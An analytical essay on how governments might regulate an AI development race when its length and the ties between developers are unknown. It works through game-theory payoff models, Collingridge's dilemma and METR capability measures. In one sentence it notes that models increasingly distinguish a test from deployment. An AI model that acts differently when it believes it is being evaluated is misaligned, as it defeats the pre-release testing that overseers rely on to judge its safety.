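# Regulating an AI development race when the timeline and the ties between developers are unknown

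## The decision a regulator faces

Companies in several countries are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Precautions such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release make their systems safer, but take time and money. A government therefore has to decide how strictly to enforce safety, and when to start. Enforcing it now may prevent innovation that would have done a lot of good, while waiting may mean acting only after the harm is done or the industry is too entrenched to change course. In The Conversation, researchers who build mathematical models of AI competition cite better cancer diagnosis and climate modelling as benefits of AI, and autonomous weapons and discrimination against disadvantaged groups as harms.

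### What makes it a race

An AI development race is a competition in which the first developer to reach a decisive capability gains far more than the rest, and skipping safety work makes a developer faster. The pressure to skip safety work depends on both conditions, because a careful developer can accept finishing later if the runner-up also does well, and nobody gains a lead by dropping precautions that take no time.

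An AI company that delays a model for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Countries may face the same trade-off when they doubt that others will adopt comparable measures.

It is much less clear whether the winner would take nearly everything. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described many separate AI competitions with changing leaders. He thought this might change if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do a broad range of intellectual work, came to seem imminent and left little room for more than one winner. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that several advanced systems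 could coexist and developers could share safety benchmarks and testing. Even in a real contest, rivals do not always take risks to win. In a model of competing states, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, provided that the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

A race can also start because people believe one is under way. Suppose that two laboratories would both prefer to test thoroughly. If each thinks the other has begun to cut corners, each has a reason to do the same, and the suspicion becomes correct. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) therefore examines talk of a race as a danger alongside the race itself, with corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict among the possible results. Computer Weekly's *Martha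 Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a series of Cambridge University essays, whose contributors warned that the accuracy of the framing matters less than its ability to become self-fulfilling.

Some people who promote this belief have a stake in it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the largest technology companies spread the story of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and the investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. *Against the new space race* lists pressure on governments to regulate less among the problems with such rhetoric. A regulator cannot dismiss the claim, since developers who believe it will act on it, but has good reason not to rely on a developer's estimate of how close the finish is.

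### Risk and deep uncertainty

A roulette player does not know where the ball will land but does know the odds. Decision theorists call this a decision under risk. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes the standard method for making one. The decision maker lists the available actions and the possible states of the world, then writes down the outcome of each action in each state. The best action is the one with the highest average value when each state is weighted by its probability.

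In an example with invented numbers, enforcing safety avoids harm worth 40 if the race is short and loses innovation worth 10 if it is long. Enforcement is then the better choice whenever the probability of a short race exceeds 20%, because at 20% the expected harm avoided (0.2 × 40) equals the expected innovation lost (0.8 × 10).

No regulator has that probability. One expert might put it at 5% and another at 60%, while a third rejects the 40 and the 10. This is deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Helgeson's description also covers doubt about which actions will be open to the decision maker later. A regulator could still calculate with its best guess, as a strict follower of the standard method would advise. The decision would then depend entirely on that guess, because the better choice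 changes at 20%, well inside the range over which these experts disagree. *AI under great uncertainty* (2021) reaches a similar diagnosis for governments deciding whether to use AI in public services, citing the vague definition of AI, the uncertain results of using it, and the trouble policy has in keeping pace.

Two unknowns matter most for a regulator's choice of policy, and the first is how soon a developer could win. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found in a model that enforcing safety can raise the developers' average gains when a race is short and lower them when it is long. They add that a regulator needs to know only whether the race will end early or late, not the exact date. Even that is hard to establish, because experts' estimates in the surveys they cite differ widely across fields and regions.

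The other unknown is which developers compete with, copy, fund or supply one another. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that some firms compete in many markets and others in only a few, and that a firm's position in this network affects its conduct. In their simulations, unsafe work became less common when a few developers had a great many links, so a regulator that misjudges the network may misjudge the need for a rule. Some of these ties are at least partly visible. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) describes digital supply chains as tightly linked, with only a few manufacturers for many specialised components. Whether a laboratory tends to copy a particular rival is much harder to observe.

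### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge explained why waiting for better information often fails, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can still steer it but does not know what harm it will do, because the effects show only after people have deployed it widely and adjusted their behaviour around it. By the time the harm is plain, companies and users have an interest in keeping things as they are, and control has become difficult.

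Taken literally, it would make the regulation of any new technology futile, but *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, surveys some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often caught up. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments cleaned them up, but the pollutants and the ways to limit them were familiar. Nuclear power and civil aviation are more telling cases because their worst accidents are rare and hard to foresee. Their safety rested on layers of redundant protection and on a few competent organisations running the systems.

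It is unclear which of these histories AI resembles. The article puts technologies with diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest to manage, and general-purpose AI seems to fit that description. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models, most of them from the United States and China, underlie applications in many sectors. This gives a regulator something like the concentration that helped with reactors. The article also counts catching up as success only where the damage along the way is reversible. According to *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable.

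Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. A government that acts on thin evidence may entrench a useless or harmful rule, but one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed in the meantime. Collingridge objected to delay because it ends in a loss of control. The evidence dilemma adds the objection that harm may occur during the wait.

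The evidence is slow to arrive, partly because developers keep private much of what they know about their training data and the safety problems they encountered during development. Tests before release also poorly predict how a model behaves in real use, and models now more often distinguish a test from deployment. Legislation usually takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month.

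A rule made early can become outdated. Some governments, for example, decide which precautions a model needs by the amount of computation used to train it. Developers have since learned to improve a model by using more computation when it answers a question, so a model may become more capable without crossing the training threshold. But if a regulator waits for agreement, the parties with most to gain may shape that agreement. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts an argument that Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters made about fisheries, that political pressure tends to resolve uncertainty in favour of heavier exploitation.

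### Three families of policy

A mandate, such as the European Union's AI Act, requires the same precautions of every developer within its scope. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of that name. A regulator can write a mandate without knowing who influences whom, but it must decide what to require and of whom, so the problem of the ageing threshold applies here too.

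Targeted incentives reward a particular developer for safe work or penalise it for unsafe work. The researchers writing in The Conversation tested them in simulation on virtual developers. A real regulator might fine a company that releases a model without the tests it promised, or offer a grant towards the cost of an outside audit. Either one requires the regulator to tell safe work from unsafe work, and developers hold most of the information needed for that.

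Influence over key actors relies on other developers imitating them. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that careful intervention with a minority of participants could move a whole population of developers towards safety. For example, a government might persuade a leading laboratory to make a public safety commitment in the hope that others would follow. Companies already make voluntary commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that in 2025 published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which describes how the company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. They find limited evidence on whether voluntary measures work over the long term. Of the three families, this one depends most on knowing the network, since a commitment from a laboratory that nobody copies changes little.

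### Modelling a race without data

A regulator would like to know what each policy does before trying it, but there are no past AI races to learn from. Han and colleagues say they built a model because of this lack of data. They use evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population as its members copy successful ones. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, researchers have also applied this theory to climate change and nuclear war.

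The starting point is a payoff table, which lists what a player earns for each combination of its own choice and its rival's. Here a developer works either safely, paying for precautions and moving at normal speed, or unsafely, skipping them and moving faster. In one of the cases that Han and colleagues examined, the race takes 100 rounds at normal speed and the prize for winning is 10,000. Each round also brings market income of 4, which the two rivals share according to their speed, and precautions cost 1 per round. An unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast. In every round it has a 50% chance of exposure, which costs it that round's income, and it runs a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. Their formulas then give these average earnings per round:

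| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer works safely** | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| **Developer works unsafely** | 60.5 | 30.6 |

Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, so each gets 50 per round. Market income adds 2 and precautions subtract 1, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, which comes to 150 per round, and earns 1.2 per round from the market. The risk of disaster reduces its average earnings to 40% of that total, or 60.5. A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But two unsafe developers earn 30.6 each, compared with 51 if both are safe.

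Classical game theory would now work out what fully rational players choose. Evolutionary game theory assumes less of them. It takes a population of developers, 100 in this case, and lets one occasionally compare its average earnings with another's and perhaps adopt the other's behaviour. If the first earns f_A and the second f_B, the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where β is the strength of imitation. When β is zero the decision is a coin toss, and as β grows, developers copy higher earners more and more reliably. Han and colleagues set β at 0.1. A single unsafe developer among 99 safe ones earns 60.5 while the others average about 50.5, so a safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one copies it with a probability of about 73%. In the reverse situation, a lone safe developer earns 1.8 against roughly 31 for everyone else, and an unsafe developer that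 looks at it copies it only about 5% of the time.

Copying alone cannot bring back a behaviour that has died out, so the model also lets developers occasionally change behaviour at random, as if experimenting. Han and colleagues make these changes so rare that one behaviour has normally taken over the whole population before the next change occurs. They then calculate the share of time the population spends in each uniform state in the long run. With the values above, unsafe development dominates, even though the model includes developers that begin safely and then repeat their rival's previous move.

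Such a model is useful because researchers can change one assumption, such as the length of the race or the chance of exposure, and recalculate what developers end up doing. The modellers chose the numbers, so the 73% does not estimate how any real laboratory behaves. The table also counts only what developers earn, leaving out harm to everybody else. Han and colleagues acknowledge that detected unsafe work or a loss of public trust might lengthen a race, which their model does not allow for. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises existing models more broadly for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests. The copying rule is also an assumption about behaviour, and researchers can compare it with the choices of human players, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

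## When a safety rule helps and when it does harm

A safety rule helps only when developers would otherwise act in a way that leaves them worse off as a group. If they would take precautions anyway, the rule changes little. If they are better off without precautions, the rule does more harm than good. Han and colleagues separate these cases by working out whether developers earn more when all are safe or all are unsafe, and then which behaviour spreads when developers copy higher earners.

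### What a developer earns

A race takes W rounds at normal speed and W/s rounds for an unsafe developer, where s is its speed advantage. In each round, developers share the market income b, and a safe developer pays the safety cost c. Unsafe work is detected with probability p_fo, in which case a safe rival receives all of b. The last column below uses the values from the earlier example, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.5.

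| Developer | Rival | Income per round | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p_fo) × s × b/(s + 1) | 1.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 | 1.5 |

The bottom row has a squared term because two unsafe rivals lose the market's income only when both are found out in the same round. If only one is found out, the other takes all the income.

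The prize B adds B/(2W) per round for each member of a safe pair, sB/(2W) for each member of an unsafe pair, and sB/W for an unsafe developer racing a safe one. A developer that always skips precautions faces a disaster risk of p_r, so on average it keeps a share 1 − p_r of its total. One that skips them in half of the rounds runs half the risk. With B = 10,000, W = 100 and p_r = 0.6, these formulas give the earnings in the earlier payoff table.

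Besides always-safe and always-unsafe developers, the model includes conditionally safe ones, which start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Such reciprocity often sustains cooperation in repeated games, because a player who cheats soon suffers for it. In a short race, however, retaliation hardly hurts an unsafe rival. The conditionally safe developer falls behind in the first round, then matches its rival's speed but never catches up. The rival still takes the whole prize and earns 60.6 per round, while the conditionally safe developer earns 1.5, less than the 1.8 it would have earned by staying safe.

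### The early race

In an early race the prize outweighs the income along the way (B/W is much larger than b). In the worked case the prize is worth 100 per round and the market pays 4. It is therefore possible to ignore the market income and the cost of precautions, which leaves each of two safe developers with B/(2W) and each of two unsafe ones with (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W). The safe pair does better when

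1 > (1 − p_r) × s, or p_r > 1 − 1/s.

At s = 1.5 the two pairs break even at a disaster risk of one third.

To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues compare two newcomers. One is a single safe developer in an unsafe population, the other a single unsafe developer in a safe population. If the safe newcomer is more likely to take over, safety is "risk-dominant". In a large population this comes down to asking which behaviour earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize from a safe rival and none of it from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, in both cases s times sooner and subject to the disaster risk. Copying therefore favours safety when

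1/2 > (1 − p_r) × s × (1 + 1/2), or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5 this threshold is 0.78. Including the neglected market income and safety cost lowers it only to 0.77 and leaves the other threshold at 0.33.

The thresholds divide early races into three zones. In the compliance zone, above 0.78, safety is best for the developers and they choose it on their own. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, speed is best and they choose that on their own too. In the dilemma zone, between the thresholds, developers end up unsafe although they would all earn more by being safe.

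Two safe developers earn 51 each per round, whatever the disaster risk. Two unsafe ones earn 61.2 each when the risk is 0.2, 30.6 when it is 0.6 and 7.65 when it is 0.9. Enforcing safety at a risk of 0.6 therefore raises each developer's earnings by about 20 per round. At 0.2 the same rule lowers them by about 10, which is over-regulation. At 0.9 it prevents a large loss, but copying would have prevented that loss in the long run anyway.

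Both thresholds depend on the speed advantage:

| Speed advantage (s) | Safety is better for all above | Copying favours safety above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Even a regulator that knew the disaster risk was exactly 0.6 could not tell from that alone whether to enforce precautions. Enforcement would help if skipping precautions made developers twice as fast, but do harm if it made them three times as fast.

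The dilemma also changes as the risk rises. In the worked case, up to a risk of about 0.66, a developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does. Above that level, it earns more by matching its rival, whether that rival is safe or unsafe. Developers then need to switch to safety together, and a rule that got them to do so might meet little resistance afterwards.

Part of this problem remains in the compliance zone. Even at a risk of 0.9, a developer facing an unsafe rival earns 7.65 by being unsafe and only 1.8 by being safe, so an industry that is already unsafe may be slow to change. Han and colleagues accept that encouragement can be useful in the compliance zone, but their reason is that developers that are still experimenting may not yet reliably copy the most profitable behaviour.

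### The late race

In a late race the income along the way outweighs the prize. Han and colleagues set W at one million in their simulations, which makes the prize worth 0.01 per round while the market still pays 4. Without the prize, each of two safe developers earns b/2 − c and each of two unsafe ones earns (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²) × b/2. Safety is better for the group when

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b × (1 − p_fo²)).

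The threshold no longer depends on speed, since two unsafe developers share the same market as two safe ones however fast they work. It now depends on how likely unsafe work is to be detected. With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold disaster risk is 0.50 if unsafe work is never detected and 0.33 if it is detected half the time. Once the detection probability passes about 0.71, safety is better at any disaster risk.

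Copying favours the always-safe strategy over the always-unsafe one when

p_r > 1 − (a safe developer's two incomes) / (an unsafe developer's two incomes),

where the two incomes are those against a safe and an unsafe rival. When p_fo is zero, this becomes

p_r > (4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)) / (b(1 + 3s)),

or 0.64 with the values used here. When p_fo is 0.5, the safe incomes add up to 2.8 and the unsafe ones to 2.7, so copying favours safety even without any risk of disaster.

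Cimpeanu and colleagues print both late-race conditions with the inequality sign reversed, and give the copying condition only for the case of zero detection. The reversed signs must be a misprint, because their text describes the lines as boundaries above which safety is preferred or favoured. A higher risk of disaster makes precautions more attractive in a late race, as it does in an early one.

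The surprising part is what happens when the disaster risk is low. Suppose that it is 0.2 and that unsafe work comes to light half the time. Leaving out the prize, the average earnings per round are:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer works safely** | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| **Developer works unsafely** | 0.96 | 1.20 |

A developer earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does, but two unsafe developers earn 1.20 each and two safe ones only 1.00. A safe developer gains partly by picking up the customers of a rival whose unsafe work has come to light. That gain is a transfer between the two developers, while the cost of precautions reduces their combined earnings. This is a dilemma zone in which developers are too careful. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking there, and find that weaker monitoring would raise social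 welfare, which in their model means the developers' average earnings. Very strong monitoring would also end the dilemma, by making safety the better choice for the group, but at a lower level of welfare.

The paper describes the risk-taking as speedy innovation, but its formula supports a narrower reading. With no detection, the group threshold reduces to 2c/b, the share of a developer's market income spent on precautions. At c = 1 and b = 4 that share is one half, which is a very heavy burden. If precautions took a tenth of income instead (c = 0.2), the threshold would fall from 0.50 to 0.10. The dilemma in the table would also disappear, because two safe developers would earn 1.80 each and two unsafe ones still 1.20. The case for relaxing safety in a long race therefore depends on how expensive the precautions are, which a regulator can at least try to estimate.

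### A gap in the treatment of retaliation

Where detection is weak, the advice to encourage risk-taking also depends on the conditionally safe developers. In a long race against an unsafe rival, such a developer is unsafe in every round but the first and earns the unsafe income. Han and colleagues find that copying favours it over an always-unsafe developer once the disaster risk exceeds half the group threshold. With no detection, the group threshold is 0.50, so copying favours the conditionally safe developer above 0.25, and caution is excessive between these two values.

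The payoff table in their preprint, however, assigns no disaster risk to the retaliating developer, although the text makes the risk proportional to the share of unsafe rounds. Cimpeanu and colleagues offer a possible explanation by tying the disaster to omissions by the winning team. A retaliating developer always finishes behind its unsafe rival, so under that definition it bears no disaster risk. The 2026 experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, uses a similar rule. Each player's risk grows with their own share of unsafe choices, but only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback.

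Such a rule is easier to defend in a short race, where nearly all the money is in the prize. In a late race the winner's prize is negligible, and it is odd that a disaster should wipe out one developer's market income and spare another that took almost the same risks. If the retaliating developer bears the full risk, copying favours it when

(b/2 − c) + (1 − p_r) × U > 2 × (1 − p_r) × U,

where U is the unsafe pair's income per round, (1 − p_fo²) × b/2. This simplifies to exactly the condition under which safety is better for the group. The gap between 0.25 and 0.50 closes, and with it goes the reason for encouraging risk-taking when nobody detects unsafe work.

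Leaving out conditional developers, as Cimpeanu and colleagues do, reverses the advice. With no detection, safety is better for the group when the risk is above 0.50, but copying favours it only above 0.64, so developers with a risk between these values cut corners and end up worse off. The late-race case for risk-taking holds up better when the probability of detection is above roughly 18%, where the always-safe strategy spreads even at risks too low to justify it.

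### Where early ends and late begins

The labels "early" and "late" describe the two ends of a scale. In the worked case, with a detection probability of 0.5, the full formulas place the group threshold at 0.33 for a race of any length. This is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but a useful one, because it isolates the effect of race length on behaviour:

| Rounds at normal speed (W) | Copying favours always safe above a risk of |
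|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |

When developers err, they cut corners in races shorter than 10,000 rounds and are too careful in longer ones. With a disaster risk of 0.6, enforcing safety changes the outcome only in races shorter than about 2,300 rounds, the length at which the prize per round has fallen to roughly the level of the market income.

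A round has no fixed duration, so these numbers can't be converted into months or years. A race is early when the prize per round is large compared with ordinary income. If the prize were ten times as large, a race could take ten times as many rounds and still produce almost the same incentives. Developers can therefore be under strong pressure to cut corners even when the finish is distant, if they expect a large enough prize.

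Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) told a general audience that a single rule for races of every length would have poor results, and that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate. But in the model, this advice holds when the races have similar stakes and their disaster risk lies in the dilemma zone. A short race with a trivial risk needs no rule, and a longer race with an enormous prize may need regulation more urgently than a shorter one.

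### More racers and shared disasters

Most of these results concern two developers at a time. With N developers in the same early race, safety is still better for the group above 1 − 1/s, because everybody's share of the prize shrinks equally. Copying, however, favours safety only when

p_r > 1 − 1 / (s × N × H_N), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

At s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.88 with three, 0.94 with five and 0.98 with ten. One unsafe developer is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer. The dilemma zone therefore grows and the compliance zone shrinks. Han and colleagues write that the compliance zone disappears, but by their formula it only approaches zero as the number of developers increases. A regulator cannot count on fear of disaster to make developers act safely in a crowded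 race, even when the risk is 90%.

In a late race, crowding instead strengthens the model's case against precautions. With no detection, safety is better for the group only when the risk is above Nc/b. At b = 4 and c = 1, this threshold is 0.50 for two developers and 0.75 for three. It reaches 1 for four, because four safe developers would spend the entire market income on precautions. Han and colleagues raise b to 6 for their simulations with five developers. The threshold rises with the number of developers because the model keeps the market at a fixed size while every entrant pays the full cost of safety. It would be different if developers opened up new markets or shared the cost of testing. The version with many developers also assumes that either all unsafe developers in a group are detected or none are.

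Han and colleagues also examine disasters that spread, destroying part of a safe rival's earnings along with everything the unsafe developer has gained. In an early race this does not change the thresholds, because a safe developer that is losing to an unsafe one has few earnings for a disaster to destroy. In a late race the safe developer has market income at risk, so caution protects it less and copying favours unsafe work over a wider range of risks. Because the group earns more without precautions in that range, Han and colleagues count the change as a gain in welfare and a reason for less regulation.

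This version of a shared disaster is incomplete, however, because a rival's disaster can harm a safe developer but not an unsafe one. If each unsafe developer instead runs its own independent risk and either disaster ruins both, an unsafe pair keeps its earnings with probability (1 − p_r)². In an early race, safety is then better for the group when p_r is above 1 − 1/√s. At s = 1.5, this lowers the threshold from 0.33 to 0.18. Fully shared disasters therefore widen the range of risks in which enforcing safety benefits the group.

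### Testing the assumptions

Han and colleagues measure welfare by earnings per round, and the innovation zone of an early race depends on that choice. At a disaster risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers earn 61.2 each per round and two safe ones earn 51. But the unsafe race lasts only 67 rounds, while the safe one lasts 100. Over the whole race, an unsafe developer can expect to earn 4,080 and a safe one 5,100, because the prize is the same in both races but the unsafe pair may lose it in a disaster.

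Counting by the round makes sense if a developer that finishes early can go straight on to another race of the same kind. For a decisive capability that is reached only once, it amounts to assuming that a prize is worth 50% more if it arrives a third sooner. If arriving sooner had no value of its own, safety would be better for the group in an early race at practically any disaster risk, but copying would favour safety only above a risk of 0.67, so the dilemma zone would run from almost zero to 0.67. Before a regulator accepts that a strict rule would sacrifice innovation, it therefore needs to know how much the world would gain from having the technology earlier.

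Han and colleagues say that AI development should also benefit interested users in society, but the comparison behind the thresholds leaves out effects on outsiders. With the same risk of 0.2 and the per-round measure that favours speed, being unsafe brings the pair an extra 20.4 per round, or about 1,360 over 67 rounds. Each developer has a 20% chance of a disaster, so the expected number of disasters is 0.4, and harm to outsiders of more than 3,400 per disaster, about a third of the prize, would cancel the gain. Users might also benefit from getting a useful product sooner, which would count in favour of speed. But for accidents that mainly harm the public, the model's thresholds are too high, and a regulator that relied on them would intervene too rarely.

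The strategies are also crude, because a real developer can shorten a test without cancelling it and can become more or less careful as its position changes. The 2026 experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a maximum disaster risk of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The early-race thresholds place 0.6 in the dilemma zone and 0.9 in the compliance zone, so participants should have chosen safe development considerably more often at 0.9. A preregistered comparison of these two risk levels showed no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict unsafe choices either.

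Other patterns emerged from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead, although the effect of position also depended on what they had done in the previous round.

This does not refute the thresholds. They describe where a population settles after its members have copied one another for a long time, whereas the participants played a race that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The researchers fitted the results with a new evolutionary model that included players who start unsafe and then copy their opponent. The model fit best when imitation was very weak and players often changed their behaviour at random. Under these conditions the boundaries between the zones become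 less sharp, and a regulator should not expect developers to become careful merely because the risk has passed 0.78.

The winner-takes-all prize has an equally large influence. If the runner-up in an early race kept a quarter of the prize, collecting it at the end of its own 100 rounds, then with s = 1.5 copying would favour safety above a risk of 0.60 instead of 0.78. The case with a risk of 0.6 would then lie on the edge of the dilemma zone, whereas it is well inside the zone when the winner takes everything.

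*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, the 2026 review whose lead author is Han, calls for models of this kind of market, in which open-source and commercial systems serve different uses and budgets. It also mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing extraordinary AI profits widely, and raises the question of when such schemes would reduce competitive pressure. The review also calls for future models to include users, whose trust or distrust could speed up a race or slow it down. In the 2020 model, users respond only by refusing a product after its unsafe development is discovered. That model also leaves out ties between developers, since each developer competes with and can copy all the others.

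The length of the race is also an assumption. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, presents a version in which nobody knows when the race will end. After each round, there is a fixed probability that another will be needed, and W is the average number of rounds. The model still needs a value for W, which the developers' conduct does not affect. Han and colleagues also treat a distant goal such as artificial general intelligence as the outcome of one race, though they acknowledge that it may require solving several problems, each with its own race and time-scale. A regulator could then face an early race in one part of the industry and a late race in another.

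Han adds that, besides knowing the time-scale, a regulator would have to estimate how much risk unsafe work creates and how much developers gain from it. He notes that the data for these estimates usually do not exist while a technology is young.

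## Judging how soon the race could be won

A regulator following the advice of Han and colleagues only needs to tell an early race from a late one. This is easy in their examples, where one race lasts 100 rounds and the other a million, but a real race may fall somewhere in between.

### Between early and late

With the model's values, the prize per round equals the market income per round when the race lasts 10,000/4 = 2,500 rounds, but nothing changes abruptly at that length. The table shows the range of disaster risk that the dilemma zone covers in races of different lengths, calculated from the model's full formulas for always-safe and always-unsafe developers.

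| Rounds at normal speed | No detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34–0.78 | 0.33–0.77 |
| 2,500 | 0.40–0.73 | 0.33–0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.45–0.68 | None |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50–0.64 | None |

Without detection, enforcing safety cannot raise the developers' earnings if the disaster risk is below about a third, or lower them if it is above one half. The length of the race determines whether a rule helps or harms only when the risk is between those values. With 50% detection, the length affects whether developers need a rule, but a rule that would help in a short race never does harm in a long one.

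A regulator that cannot tell whether the race is early or late should therefore focus on estimating the disaster risk. If it believes the risk is above one half, it can regulate the race as if it were early. If the race turns out to be late, the rule would at worst require what developers already do. This reasoning leaves out the cost of administering the rule and any harm to outsiders.

Money is easier to relate to calendar time than the model's rounds are. The dividing line is the race length at which the market's total yield, with development at normal speed, equals the prize. If, to use invented numbers, the AI market yields $100 billion a year and winning is worth $1 trillion, the line is at ten years, and with 50% detection the dilemma zone closes only at 40 years. At a disaster risk of 0.4, enforcement is the better policy in the model whether the race takes five years or twenty, so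 forecasters who disagree that much could still agree on the policy. However, these results depend on the size of the prize, which is also unknown.

### Measures of progress

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a large set of tasks and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half of the time.

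The horizons of the leading models had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, horizons would grow from one working day to one working year, about 250 times as long, in eight doublings, or 32 months. If each doubling took eight months, the same growth would take more than five years.

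Such an extrapolation soon goes beyond what the tests can measure. Once models can do nearly all the tasks in a set, their scores reveal little about how much more they could do, so METR extended its tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

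Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If winning the race depends on choosing good research directions, progress on tasks with checkable answers may make a win look closer than it is.

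Statisticians have also questioned METR's original scale, which assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so that every tenfold increase in time adds the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The assumption nearly held outside that range, so the main risk is in extrapolating from the period when models were advancing from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks.

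The times that humans need for the tasks are uncertain as well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and tasks that no human had completed, for which METR used an estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would shift the date of any given horizon by about five months, which a regulator could tolerate. It would be more serious if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled testers, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check, because the doubling time itself might then be wrong.

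A more basic objection is that test tasks differ from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. Naam attributes the gap partly to selection, because tests that a machine can mark favour tidy tasks.

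The growth was also slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses human researchers. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. So a regulator should not count the group's forecasts and METR's trend as independent evidence.

At the fast end of the forecasts, thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help. Naam does not expect this so soon. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as winning. Automating AI research might decide the race long before any system could do every human job, so a regulator has to settle which capability it is worried about before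 comparing dates.

### Reports from inside the companies

The companies can see further ahead than anyone else. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The results covered three models that Anthropic had trained but not released.

METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests on a single scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

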